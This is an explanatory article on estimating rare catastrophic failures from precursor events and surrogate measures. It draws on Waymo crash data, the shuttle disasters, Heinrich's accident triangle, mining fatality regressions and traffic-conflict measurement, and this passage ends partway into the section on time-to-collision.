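# Estimating Rare Catastrophic Failures from Precursor Events and Surrogate Measures

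## Why estimate a rare failure from more frequent events?

Precursor analysis estimates how often a rare, serious accident will happen from milder events that happen more often. It has traditionally been used in aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power and the chemical industry. The National Academy of Engineering observed in *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) that accidents in these fields can be extremely severe and very infrequent, so waiting for enough of them to measure their rate would take too long and cause too much harm. Road engineers similarly use near-crashes to estimate crash rates, and drug trials often track a laboratory value instead of deaths.

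A large count of mild events gives a good estimate of the rate of serious ones if the link between them is well known. If the link is only assumed, the estimate may be badly wrong even though it looks precise.

### When there is little to count

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, is a convenient case because it publishes its numbers. By March 2026 its cars had covered 220.6 million miles in five cities with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is a 94% reduction, from an expected 50 crashes to about 3. Quartz (2026) reported concerns that the cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads and that much of the data comes from Waymo or its research partners. Still, chance alone does not explain a difference this large.

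Nobody can say with much accuracy how low the rate is, though. A count of 3 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance, a fourteenfold range. The rate of fatal crashes is even harder to estimate, and Waymo does not report them separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* gives the usual yardstick that a fleet needs about 300 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it averages at least 100 million miles between fatal crashes, which is roughly the human figure. The software also changes as the miles accumulate. Waymo mostly pools the miles of all versions, since splitting them would reduce statistical power, so its figures describe an average over old and new software.

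In Atlanta, Waymo's fleet had driven only 5.4 million miles. Waymo (2026) calculates that a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as a human driver would also have had none about 30% of the time, so this is weak evidence that Waymo is safer. The evidence from crashes with any injury is much stronger. Human drivers would have had about 35 of them and Waymo had about 5, a difference far too big to be chance. Someone interested in serious crashes might therefore use the injury crashes instead, but whether that is legitimate depends on how the rates of the two kinds of crash are related.

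### The terms, and one identity

A precursor is an event or condition that is part of a possible path to a serious failure but stops short of it. The National Academy of Engineering defined precursors broadly, as every condition, event or sequence that leads up to an accident, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts only those that meet a severity threshold.

A near miss is a precursor in which harm was possible but did not occur. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood its instructions and narrowly missed a mountain. Six weeks later, in similar conditions, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made a similar mistake and flew into the same mountain, killing everyone on board. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

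The two flights differ in their barriers, the safeguards that must fail for a precursor to become an accident, such as a terrain alarm or a second pilot who checks the altitude. The conversion factor is the probability that a given precursor ends in the serious failure. If two barriers remain and each fails one time in ten, independently of the other, the conversion factor is 1 in 100. If a single cause can disable both at once (common-cause failure), the conversion factor can be close to 1 in 10.

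A surrogate measure is any quantity observed in place of the failure of interest, such as a count, a time interval, or a test score. The term is broader than "precursor event" because a surrogate need not lie on the path to the failure. For example, *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) examines hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on stretches of road, but many drivers brake hard when no collision is likely.

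Exposure is the amount of activity over which one counts events, such as hours worked, kilometres driven, reactor-years or model queries. Dividing a count by its exposure gives a rate. Two rates are comparable only if they count the same thing. In 2022, US vehicles travelled 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving about 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that compares its own crashed vehicles per million miles with the 1.9 figure will look much worse than it is.

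With these terms the basic identity is short. Let $\lambda_F$ be the rate of serious failures per unit of exposure, $\lambda_P$ the rate of precursors and $q$ the conversion factor. Then

$$\lambda_F = \lambda_P \times q.$$

A plant with 100 precursors a year, of which 1 in 100 leads to a serious failure, should expect one serious failure a year. If there are several kinds of precursor, the expected number of failures is the sum of each kind's yearly frequency times its probability of leading to failure, with each failure assigned to only one kind. Failures that do not follow any counted precursor need a separate term, which is usually missing.

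The identity holds exactly only if $\lambda_P$ includes the precursors that became accidents. Leaving them out makes almost no difference when $q$ is tiny, but it can matter for road crashes. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* uses 13 crashes and 38 near crashes. Dividing the crashes by the near crashes alone gives 34%, while dividing by all 51 events gives 25%.

### What a large count buys

Independent random events scatter, so a count of $n$ has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The US Federal Highway Administration illustrates this with road junctions that average four crashes a year. Over three years the mean is 12 crashes, and even if all the junctions were equally dangerous, most would record anything from 5 to 19. Getting most of them within 20% of the true mean takes 100 crashes, or 25 years. (These ranges are two standard errors wide on each side; the percentages below are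 single standard errors.)

Now suppose an operation has had 4 serious failures and 400 precursors. The direct estimate from the 4 failures has a relative error of about 50%. The precursor rate, from 400 events, has an error of only 5%. But the estimate that anyone wants is the precursor rate times the conversion factor, and the conversion factor has an error too. If that relative error is $c$, and the two errors are independent, they combine as

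$$\text{relative error of } \lambda_F \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_P} + c^2},$$

where $n_P$ is the number of precursors.

| What one counts | Error in the conversion factor | Error in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 failures | none needed | 50% |
| 400 precursors | 0% | 5% |
| 400 precursors | 30% | 30% |
| 40,000 precursors | 30% | 30% |
| 400 precursors | 50% | 50% |
| 400 precursors | 100% | 100% |

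A 30% error in the conversion factor removes nearly all the gain from the large count, and counting a hundred times as many precursors would not restore it. The precursors give a better estimate than the direct count only if the conversion factor is accurate to better than about 50%. The accuracy required depends on the number of failures. An operation with 100 failures already has a direct estimate accurate to 10%, and few conversion factors are that accurate. With no failures, the direct estimate is so uncertain that even a crude conversion factor may improve on it.

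The conversion factor also has to come from somewhere else. Suppose the operation estimates it from its own history, as 4 failures out of 400 precursors. Writing $n_F$ for the number of failures and $T$ for the exposure, the estimated failure rate is then

$$\frac{n_P}{T} \times \frac{n_F}{n_P} = \frac{n_F}{T}.$$

If the conversion factor is estimated from the same data as the precursor rate, the precursor count cancels, which leaves the 4 failures and their 50% error. Estimating the factor to within 30% by counting takes about 11 failures, and these have to come from other sites, other years or other parts of the system. The resulting estimate is therefore only as reliable as the resemblance between the setting where the failures occurred and the setting where the factor is applied.

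### Where the conversion factor comes from

The fact that earlier precursors came to nothing can be a poor guide to the conversion factor. Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, describes an example at NASA. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints on several earlier flights, all of which had landed safely. On one of them, the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode, that the depth of erosion varied between flights for reasons nobody understood, and that the formula for predicting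 it came from fitting a curve to data that differed from it by up to a factor of two. NASA had a respectable count of precursors but had more or less made up the conversion factor.

The loss of Columbia in 2003 followed a similar history. Insulating foam had struck the shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had usable pictures, and the strikes came to seem routine. But by the standard bound for zero observed failures, about 60 harmless strikes rule out only conversion factors above roughly 1 in 20, which is far too high a risk to take on nearly every flight. The National Academy of Engineering calls such events inherently ambiguous because the precursor is evidence of danger, while the absence of an accident is evidence of safety. People can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same near misses, and both sides have a point until someone estimates the conversion factor and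 its error.

People have four main ways of doing so.

- A fixed ratio assumes that one serious failure goes with a set number of milder events, as in the ratio that H. W. Heinrich made famous for workplace injuries.
- A regression fits past accidents to past precursors and their circumstances, as *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* does for near-crashes on the road.
- A logical model of the barriers works out the probability that every safeguard still standing after the precursor would also have failed, which is how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission scores events at reactors.
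- Extrapolation of a tail fits a curve to the most extreme values of some measure of closeness, such as the seconds left before a collision, and reads off how often the measure would reach zero.

None of them is easy to carry out well. Road safety has far more accidents to learn from than spaceflight or nuclear power, yet Porter, Kersavage and colleagues write in *Estimating Effectiveness of Safety Treatments in the Absence of Crash Data* that establishing the link between surrogates and crashes has been a challenge.

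### What a precursor has to satisfy

A usable precursor lies on the path to the failure, or at least shares its causes. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) sets two tests for using near-crashes as stand-ins for crashes. The causal mechanism should be the same or similar, and the two frequencies should be strongly associated under different settings. Relaxing the first test gives more events to count. VTTI's data contain 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 milder "critical incidents". Using critical incidents instead of near-crashes cuts the counting error from about 4% to about 1%, but this makes the ratio of crashes to precursors very little more precise, because the count of 69 crashes has an error of 12%. Critical incidents are also further removed from a crash, and more of them may have nothing to do with one. A later Virginia Tech study, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes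 as Surrogates for Crashes*, rated events by severity and endorsed near-crashes for modelling safety specifically at high and moderate severity.

People or instruments also have to record the precursor consistently. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports from pilots, controllers and others. In *Flirting with Disaster*, a 2005 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther note that its reports increased tenfold between 1983 and 1991 while accident rates stayed roughly constant. Multiplying the number of reports by a fixed conversion factor would have predicted ten times as many accidents. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, concludes more generally that changes in the number of voluntary reports do not reliably indicate changes in safety. Railway equipment automatically logs each train that passes a red signal, so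 that count does not depend on drivers' willingness to report.

The hardest requirement is that the conversion factor $q$ stays the same across places, over time and after an intervention. If it does, a precursor is somewhat useful even when $q$ is unknown, because $q$ cancels when one compares two periods, so halving the precursor rate halves the failure rate. If $q$ changes, the comparison is wrong, and one cannot detect the error from the precursor count alone. For example, an automatic brake that acts only in the last half-second turns crashes into near-crashes, so the near-crash count rises as the road gets safer.

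Waymo's figures contain what looks like a real case. Among human drivers, about 6% of injury crashes involve a serious injury or a death (roughly 50 out of 860, over the distance that Waymo has driven). At that rate, about 9 of Waymo's roughly 157 injury crashes would have been serious, but only 3 are on record. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. Some of the gap may come from the records, since Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it can obtain the police report. The company also scaled up the human injury count to allow for unreported crashes but left the serious count alone, which lowers the human ratio and, if anything, makes the gap too small. The simplest explanation is that this fleet's injury crashes are milder than human ones, and that a conversion factor from human driving overstates its serious crashes about threefold. The error here is on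 the cautious side, but if a driver's few crashes were unusually violent, an estimate based on its injury crashes would make it look safer than it was.

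## Do near misses and minor injuries predict deaths at work?

H. W. Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company published the best-known conversion factor in workplace safety, a fixed ratio, in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety trainers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the tip. Some companies have built their whole safety system on the idea that reducing the number of accidents at the base also reduces the number of major injuries.

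### What Heinrich counted

Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because his files are missing. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) reports asking Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, whether he had found the original research. Petersen replied that he and his co-author had only the earlier editions to work from.

Accounts disagree about the number of cases behind Heinrich's 300-29-1 ratio. *Examining the foundation*, a feature on Heinrich in the trade magazine Safety+Health, gives 75,000, while *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) gives about 50,000. The passages that Manuele quotes from Heinrich's book explain the 75,000 but do not support the 50,000. The 75,000 consist of 12,000 closed insurance claims and 63,000 records from plant owners, and Heinrich used them for a different claim, that unsafe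 acts cause 88% of accidents, unsafe conditions cause 10%, and 2% are unpreventable. For the ratio, the first three editions mention only "a most interesting and absorbing study". The fourth, published 28 years after the first, gives a figure of over 5,000 cases.

Manuele also doubts the figure of 5,000 cases. If 300 of every 330 accidents injured nobody, more than 4,500 of the cases would have been no-injury accidents, and Heinrich himself wrote that hardly any data on such accidents existed. Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents without reporting new data to explain the changes. He wrote in the first edition that they "all have the same cause". In the second he instead called them similar and of the same kind, and in the third he added that they involved the same person. Taken literally, the third description means that somebody followed individual workers through hundreds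 of accidents of one kind.

Heinrich's definitions matter more than the missing files. By "major injury" he meant any case that an employer reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and by "minor injury" a scratch, bruise or cut that needed only first aid. He added that most major injuries were not deaths, fractures or dismemberments. Manuele describes a safety director who thought that one death and 30 lost-time injuries in a year had confirmed Heinrich's progression, but all 31 were major injuries by Heinrich's definitions. So even if the ratio was accurate in 1931, it could not be used to estimate deaths from near misses.

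Heinrich also wrote that a careless act occurs about 300 times before a serious injury results. This is true only on average. If every accident independently had a 1 in 330 chance of causing a major injury, there would be a 10% chance of one within the first 35 accidents, and an even chance by about the 230th. The chance also varies widely between accidents. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who rides a hoist to the tenth floor and, within minutes, backs into an unguarded opening. Under Heinrich's ratio, the worker would have a 10 in 11 chance of being unhurt.

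### Other ratios

Several people have since calculated their own ratios. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) lists the best-known results beside Heinrich's. Frank Bird and George Germain's ratio of 1-10-30-600 is now more widely used than Heinrich's. Fletcher studied 50 plants that one multinational company owned in 12 countries, and Tye used reports from 2,000 enterprises.

| Study | Top tier | Minor injuries | Property damage | No injury |
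|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | 1 major injury | 29 | not counted | 300 |
| Bird and Germain, 1969 | 1 major injury | 10 | 30 | 600 |
| Fletcher, 1972 | 1 major injury | 19 | 175, including near misses | (in the 175) |
| Tye, 1975 | 1 death | 3, plus 50 first-aid cases | 80 | 400 |

Part of the spread comes from loose categories. Rebbitt's article labels Bird and Germain's 30 as property damage in a table and as near misses in a diagram. Some triangles also use estimates rather than counts in their lower tiers. The one that Rebbitt reproduces from the oil company ConocoPhillips has 1 death above 300,000 "at-risk behaviors", with the 300,000 marked as an estimate.

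Differences between industries are far larger. In figures from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, there were 48 non-injury accidents for each reportable injury in food manufacturing, 126 in oil production, 195 in a hospital and 3,569 in construction. Using the food manufacturing ratio on a building site would give an estimate wrong by a factor of about 74. The ratio also changes over time. In the British Labour Force Survey, there were about 7 injuries with three or fewer days' absence for every major injury in 1990 and about 13 in 1995–96. According to Yorio and Moore, Taxis and colleagues looked for a fixed ratio in healthcare and found no evidence of one.

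Most national statistics have the general shape of a pyramid, with fewer serious accidents than minor ones, and Jörgensen (2015) notes the same shape in the European Union's statistics. This is a much weaker finding than a constant ratio of minor to serious accidents.

### Three claims in one triangle

People who use the triangle often combine three claims: the ratio of minor to serious events is constant, sites with more minor events have more deaths, and cutting minor events cuts deaths in proportion. The third matters most in practice. Busch (2021), in *Preventing Industrial Accidents*, treats these as separate interpretations of the triangle, and one can be true without another. Big sites tend to have more minor injuries and more deaths, so the two can rise together across sites even if the ratio varies widely. And a ratio that has held steady for years can change when someone acts on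 one kind of minor injury and leaves the others alone.

A hypothetical site has two kinds of work. Each year, hand-tool work causes 900 minor injuries and 0.1 expected deaths, while high-energy work, such as lifting loads by crane or repairing live circuits, causes 100 minor injuries and 0.9 expected deaths. If the company buys better gloves and knives that halve both the injuries and the expected deaths from hand-tool work, the site's minor injuries fall by 45%, but its expected deaths fall by only 5%.

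| | Minor injuries | Expected deaths | Deaths per minor injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tool work | 900 | 0.1 | 1 in 9,000 |
| High-energy work | 100 | 0.9 | 1 in 111 |
| Whole site, before | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Whole site, after | 550 | 0.95 | 1 in 579 |

Minor injuries fall by 45% and expected deaths by 5%. If the company had halved the harm from high-energy work instead, minor injuries would have fallen by 5% and deaths by 45%. Minor injuries and deaths can also move in opposite directions. If high-energy work grows by 10% in the year the company introduces the new gloves, minor injuries still fall by 44%, but expected deaths rise by 4%.

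In general, let $m_k$ be the minor injuries and $d_k$ the expected deaths from work of kind $k$, and let an intervention remove a fraction $c_k$ of both. Then

$$\frac{\Delta M}{M} = \frac{\sum_k c_k m_k}{\sum_k m_k}, \qquad \frac{\Delta D}{D} = \frac{\sum_k c_k d_k}{\sum_k d_k}.$$

The two fractions are always equal if every kind of work has the same ratio $d_k/m_k$. Otherwise, they are equal only when the intervention affects dangerous and harmless work alike, for example by cutting everything by the same percentage.

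The site would not discover its mistake by counting deaths. With one expected death a year, it would need about 30 years of records before the change and 30 after to detect even a 45% fall at two standard errors, and about 3,000 years on each side to detect the actual 5% fall. Only the injury count gives quick feedback, and it looks excellent.

### Falling injury rates beside level death rates

In the United States, non-fatal injuries seem to have fallen without a matching fall in deaths. *Preventing death on the job* (Nash, 2008), written for the consultancy ORC Worldwide, reported that every major measure of non-fatal injury and illness had fallen since 2003 in the records that employers keep for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The number of deaths at work rose from 2003 to 2006, and the death rate did not change. *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities*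 (Krause, 2010) described the same pattern over ten years of national data, with recordable injuries falling steadily and death rates about level. It also included one company whose fatal injury rate rose as its recordable rate fell. Thousands of people die at work in the US each year, so chance could not have hidden a fall in deaths proportional to the fall in injuries.

Manuele adds workers' compensation data, which show that the frequency of claims fell by 54.7% between 1991 and 2008. Small claims fell most. Between 1999 and 2003, the reduction in claims of $10,000 to $50,000 was about a third of the reduction in claims under $2,000, and the reduction in claims above $50,000 was about a fifth. The cost of a claim is only a rough measure of severity. If medical costs rose faster than the inflation adjustment, some claims would have moved into a higher bracket without the injuries being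 any worse. Still, the gap is large and consistent with the death rates.

These trends refute the use of the triangle to infer a falling risk of death from a company's falling injury rate. They are weaker evidence about what would happen to deaths if minor injuries really fell by half. The recorded rate may have dropped partly because people stopped reporting injuries, and Rebbitt cites safety researchers who think poor reporting is the main reason injury and death rates diverged. If they are right, the true ratio of injuries to deaths may have changed much less than the recorded one.

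The same doubt applies to a result from construction. Rebbitt reports that Mendeloff and Burns (2013) found an inverse relationship between injuries and deaths, and he takes it to mean that deaths rise as injuries fall. But the paper's title describes a comparison between states, in which those with low non-fatal injury rates have high fatality rates and vice versa. This contradicts the claim that places with more minor injuries have more deaths, but it is little evidence about trends. A state where employers fail to record many injuries would have a low recorded injury rate and an ordinary fatality rate, which could produce at least part of the pattern.

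Critics also cite disasters. Krause names the BP refinery explosion at Texas City, the Qinghe Special Steel accident, the Upper Big Branch mine and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, and writes that in virtually every case the recordable injury rate had been low or improving for years beforehand. This pattern proves little by itself, because injury rates were also low or improving at a great many companies that had no disaster. But the examples do show that a company can have a low injury rate and a very high risk of catastrophe. Explosions and blowouts develop from things like gas leaks and faulty valves, which need not hurt anyone before the disaster.

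Krause's own study had better access to data than most, because seven large companies, including ExxonMobil, Shell and BHP Billiton, sponsored it and six of them supplied their records. He concluded that the triangle is useful as a description but not as a prediction, because the causes of serious injuries and deaths often differ from those of lesser injuries, and about 80% of the lesser injuries had little potential to be serious. If that figure is right, a company could eliminate half its lesser injuries, all from that 80%, and barely change its risk of a death.

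But Krause wrote for a consultancy that sells safety programmes, and he set out to "refine and validate" a new model the firm already had in mind. He doesn't give a sample size or explain how the analysts judged an injury's potential, and he calls for replication. The general finding is believable because it matches the national data, but the 80% figure is one consultancy's estimate from six companies.

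### Twenty-seven thousand mines

Yorio and Moore, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), ran the largest direct test, using records that mines must file with the Mine Safety and Health Administration. Earlier ratios came from whole industries or large groups of companies, so nobody could tell whether they applied to a single site. The mining records identify each mine by a fixed number, so Yorio and Moore could compare a mine's incidents in one year with its deaths in the next.

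The data cover 27,446 mines that were active for at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2012. Nearly half were sand and gravel pits, about a quarter were stone quarries and a fifth were coal mines. There were 668 mine-years with at least one death, spread over 574 mines. Yorio and Moore put the share of mine-years without a death at 86.3%, which cannot be right given those numbers. The periods for which they report mines as active imply about 99.7%.

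They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for a yes-or-no outcome. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{logit}\, P(\text{death at mine } i \text{ in year } t) = B_0 + B_1 \times (\text{incidents of one type at mine } i \text{ in year } t-1).$$

The table gives the odds ratios for each type of incident, with their 95% confidence intervals. An odds ratio of 1.10 means each extra incident in one year multiplies the odds of a death in the next year by 1.10. Deaths are so rare that the odds and the probability are almost the same. Yorio and Moore first entered each type of incident into the model alone, then all four together with the logarithm of the hours worked at the mine.

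| Incident in the previous year | Number, 2000–2012 | Entered alone | With the other types and hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 (4.84–9.09) | 1.37 (1.05–1.82) |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 (1.07–1.14) | 1.01 (0.99–1.02) |
| Reportable injury, no lost days | 47,643 | 1.19 (1.12–1.26) | 1.01 (0.98–1.04) |
| Reportable event, no injury | 22,140 | 1.08 (1.04–1.12) | 1.02 (1.01–1.03) |

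When each type of incident is analyzed alone, it is associated with a higher chance of a death the following year. The most severe type has the largest effect and the type without injury the smallest, as the triangle would suggest. But an injury with no lost days raises the odds more than an injury with lost days, which is the reverse of the triangle's order.

Much of this reflects the size of the mine. Mines that went on to have a death had averaged 5.48 lost-day injuries in the previous year, against 0.53 at the others, a tenfold difference. Per 200,000 hours worked, the figures are 3.62 and 1.70, only about double. When Yorio and Moore accounted for hours, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths. Hours worked had an odds ratio of 2.16 per unit of the natural logarithm, so a mine with twice the hours had about 70% higher odds of a death. Yorio and Moore warn that the adjustment may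 hide part of the real effect, since hours drive both injuries and deaths. But for a safety manager who already knows how much work a mine does, the roughly 147,000 ordinary injuries add very little information.

Permanently disabling injuries and events without injury still had a small effect after the adjustment. The events without injury are only the near misses that mines have to report, such as an entrapment of 30 minutes or more, an unplanned roof fall, an ignition of gas or dust, a flood, or a failure of hoisting equipment. About 75% of the 22,140 events were roof and face falls, and Yorio and Moore note that many of them could easily have killed somebody. Per hour worked, mines with a death in the following year had nearly seven times as many of these reportable events as the other mines. This study's best result for near misses is not evidence that near misses in general predict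 deaths, because it comes from events that a regulator had already selected for their potential to kill.

Yorio and Moore also calculated that about 83 events without injury have the same effect as one permanently disabling injury. The number should be lower, because odds multiply in a logistic model. Each event without injury multiplies the odds by 1.08, so about 25 of them match the factor of 6.63 for a disabling injury, or about 16 after adjustment for hours. The equivalent number is therefore about as unstable as the ratios that Yorio and Moore set out to test, and they conclude that a fixed ratio is not realistic.

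They then tried measuring severity by days lost, comparing each group with mines that had no lost or restricted days in the previous year.

| Lost or restricted days in the previous year | Odds ratio alone | With hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 1–16 days | 2.55 | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Total of 17–100 days | 6.30 | 1.75 |
| Total above 100 days | 17.34 | 2.69 |
| Average of 1–3 days per incident | 1.12 (not significant) | 0.86 (not significant) |
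| Average of 4–10 days per incident | 2.22 | 1.26 (not significant) |
| Average above 10 days per incident | 3.20 | 1.64 |

The figures here include the journal's corrections of 7 March 2018 to the results for total days. With severity measured this way, the effects rise in the order the triangle predicts, so Yorio and Moore conclude that the triangle exists in mining but depends on how one divides up severity.

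There are two reasons to discount this somewhat. Yorio and Moore chose the boundaries after trying various groupings and looking for clear breaks in the effect, so the tidy gradient is partly a result of their method. Total days lost also rises with the number of injuries as well as their severity, so the average per incident is the better measure. On that measure, with hours included, only mines averaging more than 10 lost days per incident stand out.

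Even the largest effect would not let an inspector identify which mines will have a death next year. If a mine with no lost days has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a death next year, a mine with an odds ratio of 17.34 has a chance of about 1.7%, so more than 98% of such mines would have no death. NIOSH (2018), in *The "safety triangle"*, told the public that a mine's milder incidents can help to predict a later death. That is fair if "predict" means identifying mines where a death is more likely, though still improbable.

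Yorio and Moore go further and write that establishments able to reduce their minor incidents can reduce the probability of a death, by an unknown proportion. Their regression does not test this, because it mixes differences between mines with changes over time in a single mine and includes no intervention. A badly run mine may have both more injuries and more deaths, and handing out gloves could prevent some of the injuries without improving how the mine is run.

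### Do minor and serious injuries share causes?

Cutting minor injuries reduces deaths only if the two share causes and the cut acts on those causes. Heinrich thought the causes were usually shared. Manuele quotes him as writing that the main causes of no-injury accidents are "in average cases, identical with" those of major injuries. By major injuries Heinrich meant those that need more than first aid, and his claim is more plausible for those than for deaths.

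Studies since then have had conflicting results on whether minor and severe events share the same causes. Yorio and Moore cite two of them. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) found consistent causes in low- and high-severity events on British railways, while the results of Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) support distinct causes. Yorio and Moore did not analyse causes themselves, and NIOSH lists common causes as an important subject for further research.

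Some of the disagreement may come from how coarsely people classify causes. Manuele mentions a study of 91,773 cases reported in Pennsylvania in 1953. Unsafe acts contributed to 93% of the non-fatal injuries and 97% of the deaths, and hazardous physical conditions contributed to 92% of the non-fatal injuries and 94% of the deaths. The causes of deaths and non-fatal injuries look almost identical in this study, but categories that each cover more than nine accidents in ten cannot distinguish much. A cook who cuts a finger and an electrician who touches a live conductor may both have committed an unsafe act in a hazardous place, and a finer classification would put them in different categories.

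The records are also poor. Manuele examined more than 1,700 investigation reports and judged the information on causes inadequate in about 80% of them. Heinrich had made a similar complaint much earlier in *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, telling insurance actuaries that their "cause-of-accident" code did not record causes at all. If a worker took the guard off a lathe against instructions and was hurt, the code would list the accident under lathes and gears, with nothing about the missing guard.

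Rebbitt summarises Paul Difford's defence of Heinrich against his critics. Difford points out that nobody has evidence that Heinrich was wrong, and believes that readers missed Heinrich's main message, which was to look for common causes when investigating accidents. But Difford disputes that fewer minor injuries mean proportionally fewer major ones and that all incidents share causes, and he thinks that a universal ratio would not apply to any particular industry or company. The lack of contrary evidence is also weak support for Heinrich's ratio, because the files are lost and nobody can confirm it either.

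Bob LoMastro, a safety trainer interviewed by Safety+Health, makes a better defence. He says that people take Heinrich too literally, but that in the vast majority of cases there were warnings and chances to correct the hazard before the big accident. This can be true even if minor injuries are useless as a measure. Manuele describes a death in a plant that produced a highly toxic gas with no smell or colour. The two-level alarm system had deteriorated for years and gas often leaked. An auditor had recommended replacing the alarms, management had cut the maintenance staff by a third, and supervisors let workers enter the area without testing the air. None of these precursors was a minor injury, so counting minor injuries would not have revealed the danger.

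### Counting the potentially fatal events separately

Despite his criticism, Manuele allows that frequent accidents may predict severe ones if a high-energy source was present, such as powered mobile equipment or electrical contact. This suggests counting accidents with the potential to kill separately, and Krause proposes a programme to do so. He defines a precursor of a serious injury or death as a high-risk situation in which management's controls are absent, ineffective or ignored, and which could reasonably lead to such an injury if it continued or recurred. A company would collect precursors from injury reports, near misses, safety observations and audits, look for patterns over several years, and track the rate of incidents with serious potential separately. OSHA's recording system does not make this distinction, so a worker who falls from a roof and only sprains an ankle goes into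 the same column as one who sprains an ankle on the stairs.

On the invented site, this would mean watching the 100 high-energy injuries and largely ignoring the other 900 as a guide to deaths. The smaller count is noisier, with a relative error of 10% against about 3% for all 1,000 injuries. But it is the better surrogate, because high-energy work accounts for 90% of the expected deaths and halving the hand-tool injuries no longer makes the site look safer than it is.

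Somebody has to judge which events "could reasonably" have killed. Two supervisors may disagree about the same dropped wrench, and a supervisor who wants a low rate can decide that it was harmless. Mining avoids some of this problem because the law lists events, such as an unplanned roof fall, that a mine must report whether or not anyone was hurt. Krause offers no evidence that companies that adopted his programme went on to have fewer deaths, and a single company that expects one death a year could not produce such evidence quickly.

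Nash reports on 72 fatal and near-fatal cases that 17 companies shared with ORC. Contractors were involved in 33 of them, so a company that counts only its own employees' injuries could miss nearly half of the relevant events. Companies must also decide how to respond to the events they count. Investigators cited poor equipment design, hazardous conditions and machinery as contributing causes 55 or 56 times each. The companies' most common responses were retraining (cited 41 times) and changes to procedures (40). They modified equipment 28 times and substituted a less hazardous tool or material 3 times.

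## How is a near-crash on the road measured?

Traffic engineers first measured near-crashes by counting drivers' reactions. They later moved towards measuring how close two road users came to colliding, usually in seconds, so that the count would depend less on the observer.

### From brake lights to measurements

General Motors published the first formal procedure in the late 1960s, starting with *Traffic conflict characteristics* (Perkins and Harris, 1967). *Evaluation of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* (Glennon and Thorson, 1975) describes how two people parked 100 to 300 feet from a junction, where one counted conflicts and the other counted traffic. A conflict occurred when a driver had to brake or change lanes to avoid another vehicle, and observers mostly looked for brake lights. Traffic violations such as running a red light also counted, even with no other vehicle nearby. The pair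 watched one approach for 15 minutes, spent 15 minutes writing up and moving, and then watched the opposite approach, so a ten-hour day gave two and a half hours of data on each.

Trained observers could count conflicts consistently. In Zegeer and Deen's *Traffic Conflicts as a Diagnostic Tool in Highway Safety*, pairs of observers watched the same traffic at two Kentucky junctions, and their 15-minute counts correlated at 0.86 and 0.87. But brake lights come on when a driver slows gently as well as in an emergency. At one of the junctions, 46% to 64% of conflicts were rear-end conflicts, most of them caused by congestion. B. R. Spicer of Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory objected that a count of all conflicts, mild or severe, is more closely related to traffic volume than to accidents. He graded conflicts from 1 (precautionary braking) to 5 (a collision) and counted only grades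 3 and above as serious.

Grading evasive actions does not help with events in which nobody reacts. Orsini notes in *A Conflict-Based Approach for Road Safety Analysis* that a significant number of crashes happen without any attempt to avoid them, and that drivers also brake for hazards that are not there. In 1977, researchers meeting in Oslo agreed to define a traffic conflict without mentioning braking, as an encounter in which road users would collide if their movements stayed unchanged.

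Observers still disagreed about which events met the definition. In 1983, eight national teams scored the same traffic at three junctions in Malmö, Sweden, each with its own technique. *The Malmö Study* (Grayson, Hydén and colleagues, 1984) reports that, of the 973 events that at least one team scored as conflicts, more than three teams agreed on only 111. The teams ranked the severity of events they had noticed in broadly similar ways, so most of the disagreement was about which events to record. The British team scored 387 conflicts and the Swedish team 93, so a conversion factor based on the British count would be about four times too low for the Swedish count.

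### Time-to-collision

Time-to-collision (TTC), which J. C. Hayward introduced in the early 1970s, is the time left before two road users collide if both keep their present speed and course. For a car following another at a bumper-to-bumper gap $d$,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_F - v_L},$$

where $v_F$ is the follower's speed and $v_L$ the leader's. TTC exists only while the follower is faster. It changes from moment to moment, so analysts usually keep the lowest value in the encounter.

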